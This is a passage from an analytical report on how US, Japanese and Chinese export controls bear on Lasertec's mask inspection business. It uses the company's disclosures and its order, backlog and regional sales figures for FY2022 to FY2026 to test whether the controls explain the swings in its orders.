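The exemption has critics in Congress. In a 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP examined five large toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Lasertec was not among them. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 39% of the companies' combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had greatly increased their sales to restricted Chinese firms while Washington tightened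 the rules for the American companies. Partial figures for early 2025 showed a slight fall. The committee did not investigate whether any of the companies had broken the law.

These findings help explain the political pressure on Japan, but they describe Lasertec less well. At most about a tenth of Lasertec's sales go to customers in China, and its accounts do not show how many of those customers are on a US list. However, its American competitor KLA can make the same complaint about Lasertec that the committee makes about ASML and Tokyo Electron, because KLA needs a US licence to sell a mask inspection machine to a restricted Chinese fab and Lasertec usually does not.

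The committee wants Washington to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to match US controls, and to use the FDP rule on their companies if they refuse. It argues that the United States already has the legal power to apply the rule, because every foreign tool contains chips made with US technology. BIS used the same reasoning in December 2024, so ending Japan's exemption would not require a new legal theory.

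One of the committee's proposals is a China-wide ban on tools for making advanced and "foundational" chips, which for logic chips means the 40-nanometre generation and below. It would cover all tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, as well as other tools that China can't easily replace. Lasertec's mask inspection machines do not process wafers, but the finer MATRICS models could fall into the second group. The X712 serves nodes of 90 nanometres and above, so it would be more likely to escape the ban.

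The other proposal would stop all sales of allied equipment to restricted companies, with a presumption that licence applications will be denied. That could block even an X712 if the buyer were on a list. If the ban also covered parts and servicing, it would affect machines that Lasertec has already sold. Services in all of Other Asia brought in 3.7 billion yen in FY2025, which sets an upper limit on the direct annual loss from customers in China. The indirect loss could be larger, because few fabs would buy a new machine that its maker might not be allowed to repair.

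Japan has since tightened its own rules through added controls on chip testing and measurement equipment and the October 2025 checks on unlisted goods. These changes bring Japan somewhat closer to the American approach, but METI still makes the decision. The most recent American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns advanced chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power, not chipmaking tools.

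A temporary general licence in the December 2024 rule lets factories in China receive certain US-controlled items to make equipment parts for companies from the United States and partner countries, including Japan. As BIS wrote it, the licence expires on 31 December 2026. If any of Lasertec's suppliers rely on it, they will need individual licences or other factories from January 2027, unless BIS extends it.

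### China's measures against Japanese companies

China has imposed its own restrictions on trade with Japan. Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, reported on 29 June that China had placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist. China cited national security and the need to control dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, more closely. It is unclear whether Lasertec is on either list. Defence suppliers are more obvious targets than a maker of mask inspection machines, but Lasertec's technology is important enough to the chip industry that a listing is possible.

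Unlike the American and Japanese controls, which restrict sales to China, the Chinese lists restrict what Japanese companies can buy from China. Chinese exporters may not supply dual-use goods to an organisation on the control list, and they face stricter checks when supplying them to one on the watchlist. Listing Lasertec would not by itself stop a Chinese fab from buying a MATRICS machine, though it might make the fab reluctant to depend on the company.

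The larger risk is to production. In its 2024 securities report, Lasertec warns that some of its light sources and optical parts are hard to replace, and that a supply interruption could affect development and production. It does not say which countries the parts come from. Lasertec also relies on partner companies for much of its manufacturing, so a shortage at a listed supplier could delay its machines even if Lasertec were not listed.

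Lasertec says that it monitors these risks, keeps suitable stocks and looks for alternative suppliers. Its stock of raw materials and supplies grew by 15.3 billion yen in FY2024, which may give it some protection, although the increase could simply reflect higher production. If a critical part ran out, Lasertec could have to delay machines for TSMC, Intel and Samsung as well as for China, so a long interruption could cost it far more than losing every customer in China.

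## What Lasertec has said about the controls, and how its orders moved, 2022 to 2026

Lasertec's annual reports say very little about the export controls, and the company has given other reasons for the swings in its orders. Orders fell from 272.8 billion yen in FY2024 to 105.2 billion in FY2025, then recovered to 237.5 billion in FY2026. Lost business in China can explain only a small part of the 167.5 billion yen fall, because sales to the whole Other Asia region, which includes China, were 12.7 billion in FY2024 and 23.6 billion in FY2025.

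### The company's statements in order of date

Lasertec filed its FY2022 securities report on 29 September 2022, eight days before the first US rule. In the risk paragraph on overseas business, the company warned of unexpected changes in laws and regulations, unfavourable economic conditions, and political or social disruption. It named no country and did not mention export controls.

Days after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached their understanding in January 2023, reporters contacted ten Japanese chip-related companies. Five of them, including Lasertec, said they were unaware of any contact from METI about it, according to The Japan Times of 30 January. This does not show whether METI spoke to Lasertec later, before issuing its ordinance in May.

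Lasertec filed its next securities report on 28 September 2023, when the first US rule was almost a year old and Japan's list had been in force for two months. It left the paragraph on overseas business unchanged, except that it wrote the Japanese word for "immediately" in phonetic script instead of characters. In the report of 27 September 2024, after the second US rule and a change of president, Lasertec went back to the characters and changed nothing else in the paragraph. Osamu Okabayashi led the company when it filed the first two reports, and Tetsuya Sendoda had succeeded him by the third.

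The unchanged wording is only weak evidence that Lasertec thought the controls unimportant, because "changes in laws and regulations" is broad enough to include them and the company repeated most of its other risk paragraphs from year to year. All three reports came before the December 2024 rule, so they don't show how Lasertec has described the risk since.

Lasertec has been more open about geopolitics as a source of demand. In the 2023 report, it wrote that the industry was planning new fabs around the world in response to geopolitical risk, and that Lasertec expected the equipment market to keep growing. It made the same point in December 2024 in its first integrated report, a broader account of its business for investors. A map in that report marks new and expanded fabs in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Israel, Germany, Ireland and the United States, but none in China.

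The integrated report mentions export control only as a topic for staff training and for internal audits at least once a year. Okabayashi, by then chairman, oversees a "security planning office". Japanese companies often use the word "security" for export control, so the office probably handles it, but the report does not describe its duties. Sendoda's message to investors discusses delivery times, servicing and staff, but does not mention China or the controls.

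The same report lists 28 Lasertec sites worldwide, eight of them in seven Chinese cities. China has more sites than any other country, although it brings in at most about a tenth of sales. Lasertec's Chinese customers are probably smaller and more scattered than its customers in Taiwan and Korea. The number of sites suggests that, two years after the first US rule, the company still expected to serve them.

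In its *Business Report* of September 2026, Lasertec said that geopolitical risks had raised energy prices and disrupted supply chains, but again did not mention China or export controls. Management may still have answered questions about China at the company's results briefings for institutional investors and analysts.

### Orders and backlog

Lasertec's order figures include adjustments for cancelled and changed orders. The figures below are in billions of yen. The backlogs for June 2025 and June 2026 are calculated as the previous backlog plus the year's orders minus sales. The same calculation gives exactly the backlogs Lasertec published for 2023 and 2024.

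| Fiscal year | Orders | Change | Backlog at end of June | New controls during the year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| FY2022 | 323.8 | +187% | 369.2 | None |
| FY2023 | 186.6 | −42% | 402.9 | First US rule (October 2022) |
| FY2024 | 272.8 | +46% | 462.2 | Japan's list (July 2023), second US rule (October 2023) |
| FY2025 | 105.2 | −61% | 315.9 | Third US rule (December 2024) |
| FY2026 | 237.5 | +126% | 323.0 | Japan's checks on unlisted goods (October 2025) |

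Machine orders probably fell more sharply in FY2025 than total orders. Services made up 34.7 billion yen of the FY2024 orders. If service orders stayed at that level, machine orders fell about 70%, from 238.0 billion yen to 70.5 billion.

Sales lagged orders because Lasertec takes a long time to deliver. Sendoda wrote in the integrated report that delivery took one and a half to two years on average, and could take longer. Sales therefore reached a record 251.5 billion yen in FY2025, when orders collapsed, and fell by 8.3% in FY2026, when orders more than doubled. *Lasertec Corporation Full Year Profit Falls* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, described the FY2026 results accurately, but the lower profit followed a year of weak orders and was a poor measure of new demand.

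The backlog was about 2.2 times annual sales in June 2024 and 1.4 times in June 2026. Sendoda wants to cut delivery times to between six and eighteen months, partly because long waits can lead customers to cancel. Shorter waits might also reduce orders for a while, since customers would not need to reserve machines so far ahead. Lasertec has not given this as a cause of the fall.

During FY2026 Lasertec raised its forecast for the year's orders from 170–220 billion yen to 200–240 billion, according to Investing.com's *Lasertec raises order guidance despite quarterly sales decline*. Orders for the year came in near the top of the new range. Lasertec also expected orders of around 150 billion yen per half-year through the first half of 2027. At that rate, FY2027 orders would total about 300 billion yen, more than in any year except FY2022.

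Morningstar's analyst Jing Jie Yu describes Lasertec's long-term growth outlook as robust because AI chips are becoming more complex.

### The causes management gave

Lasertec attributed the 42% fall in orders in FY2023 to weaker demand for phone and computer chips after the pandemic. Chip companies were reducing their inventories, memory makers cut investment heavily, and logic chipmakers reviewed or delayed their plans. Orders had also been unusually high in FY2022, and FY2023 orders were still 65% higher than in FY2021.

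Management attributed the larger fall in FY2025 to weak orders for ACTIS and weak demand from power-chip makers. It credited the recovery to AI-driven investment, with orders for both ACTIS and MATRICS. Investing.com's article links the higher forecast to demand for the new ACTIS A200HiT and for machines that inspect mask blanks.

Management did not name Chinese buyers in either explanation. Some of the power-chip customers could still be Chinese, but silicon carbide inspection machines are not on the control lists, so weak demand for them would point to a poor market rather than a ban. Wafer inspection of all kinds made up only about 5% of Lasertec's sales from FY2022 to FY2024, so a slump in that business could not have caused most of the fall.

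The MATRICS orders in the recovery do not necessarily involve China either. Some MATRICS machines suit mature-node fabs, but one model, the X9ULTRA, inspects EUV masks for chips of the 3-nanometre generation and beyond, using 193-nanometre light. Its customers are the same leading-edge chipmakers that buy ACTIS.

### Testing the controls as an explanation

Lasertec's sales to Other Asia were 12.7 billion yen in FY2024, the year before its orders fell by 167.5 billion yen. Those sales equal 7.6% of the fall, so even if the whole region had stopped ordering, most of the fall would remain unexplained.

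This comparison has a weakness, because the FY2024 sales came mostly from orders placed in earlier years. Lasertec's securities reports break down orders by product type but not by region, so the best substitute for regional order data is later sales by region. With a delay of one and a half to two years, machines ordered in FY2024 would mostly have reached customers in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

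| Other Asia sales used as a guide to FY2024 orders | Billion yen | Share of the FY2025 fall in orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| FY2024 | 12.7 | 7.6% |
| FY2025 | 23.6 | 14.1% |
| Twelve months to March 2026 | 28.3 | 16.9% |

The last row fits the delay best. It suggests that a complete stop in orders from Other Asia would account for about a sixth of the fall. The controls must have had a smaller effect, since China is only part of the region and Lasertec can still sell many products there.

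The test still misses cancelled orders, because they never become sales. Suppose a Chinese fab ordered machines worth 5 billion yen in FY2024 and cancelled them in FY2025. The order would raise the FY2024 total by 5 billion and the cancellation would lower the FY2025 total by 5 billion, so the fall between the two years would be 10 billion larger. To explain the rest of the fall, such cancellations would have to total about 70 billion yen, as much as all of Other Asia bought from Lasertec in the 45 months to March 2026.

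Two other comparisons lead to a similar result:

- **By product:** Lasertec's machines for EUV masks, power chips and batteries brought in 148.0 billion yen in FY2024, about 80% of machine sales. All its other machines, including those for conventional masks and displays, brought in 36.5 billion worldwide. Adding wafer inspection and battery machines gives roughly 50 billion yen for the products that Chinese customers are likely to buy. A complete loss of those sales in every country would equal about 30% of the fall.
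- **By customer:** TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought 176.3 billion yen of goods and services in FY2024, more than the entire fall in orders. Everyone else, including all Chinese-owned companies, bought 37.2 billion in FY2024 and about 52 billion in FY2025.

These comparisons also use sales instead of orders, so the percentages are rough. But they all suggest that most of the fall came from EUV equipment and the three largest customers, which is consistent with management's account of weak ACTIS orders.

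The timing of the changes in orders does not fit the controls well either. Orders fell in FY2023 and FY2025, and the United States issued a new rule in each of those years. But orders rose by 46% in FY2024, when the United States issued its second rule and Japan began requiring licences for Lasertec's own EUV inspection machines. They more than doubled in FY2026, while the main equipment controls were still in force. The United States suspended its affiliates rule that year, but this could hardly have added 132 billion yen of orders.

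Deliveries provide more direct evidence because a licence requirement applies when a machine is exported, even if the customer ordered it years earlier. A rule that blocked many shipments would therefore reduce sales within months. After Japan's list took effect in July 2023, Other Asia sales fell by 2.5 billion yen over the year. Licensing may have contributed to that drop, but it was tiny compared with the later fall in orders. After the December 2024 rule, Other Asia sales grew by a third in the nine months to March 2026.

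The deliveries are weaker evidence about new orders from China after December 2024, because most machines from those orders would not appear in sales until the second half of 2026 or later. If Chinese customers cut back because they feared losing access to parts and repairs, Other Asia sales should start to reflect it in FY2027.

### Indirect effects through other customers

The controls could also reduce orders from Lasertec's Korean and Taiwanese customers, which have fabs in China. If Samsung or SK Hynix cannot upgrade a Chinese plant, that plant may need fewer mask inspection machines. But these plants do not use EUV scanners, so this effect would not directly explain weak ACTIS orders. A company that cannot install EUV in China may instead expand at home, where it can buy the same inspection machines.

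The controls may also have reduced Lasertec's orders by lowering demand for advanced chips. US rules limit the AI chips that companies can sell to China. If this leaves TSMC with fewer chips to make, it may build less EUV capacity and buy fewer ACTIS machines. This explanation for the fall is more plausible because it concerns the product that management said was weak. Still, orders recovered on AI investment while restrictions on advanced chips remained in force. Orders might have been higher in both years without the restrictions, but Lasertec's figures cannot show by how much.

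Lasertec's largest lost opportunity may be the ACTIS machines that Chinese fabs would have bought if ASML had been able to sell them EUV scanners. Those sales are missing from Lasertec's orders every year, so their absence could leave the company permanently smaller than it would otherwise be, but it cannot explain why orders fell in FY2025 and recovered a year later.

The controls may also have helped Lasertec indirectly. Governments are subsidising fabs outside China partly because of the same security concerns that led to the controls, and Lasertec lists this construction among its main sources of long-term growth. Fabs that use EUV need ACTIS, so an EUV fab in Arizona or Ireland could be worth more to the company than a mature-node fab in China that needs only conventional mask inspection. But some of these fabs would have gone ahead without the controls, so only part of the benefit can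 be counted as offsetting the business lost in China.
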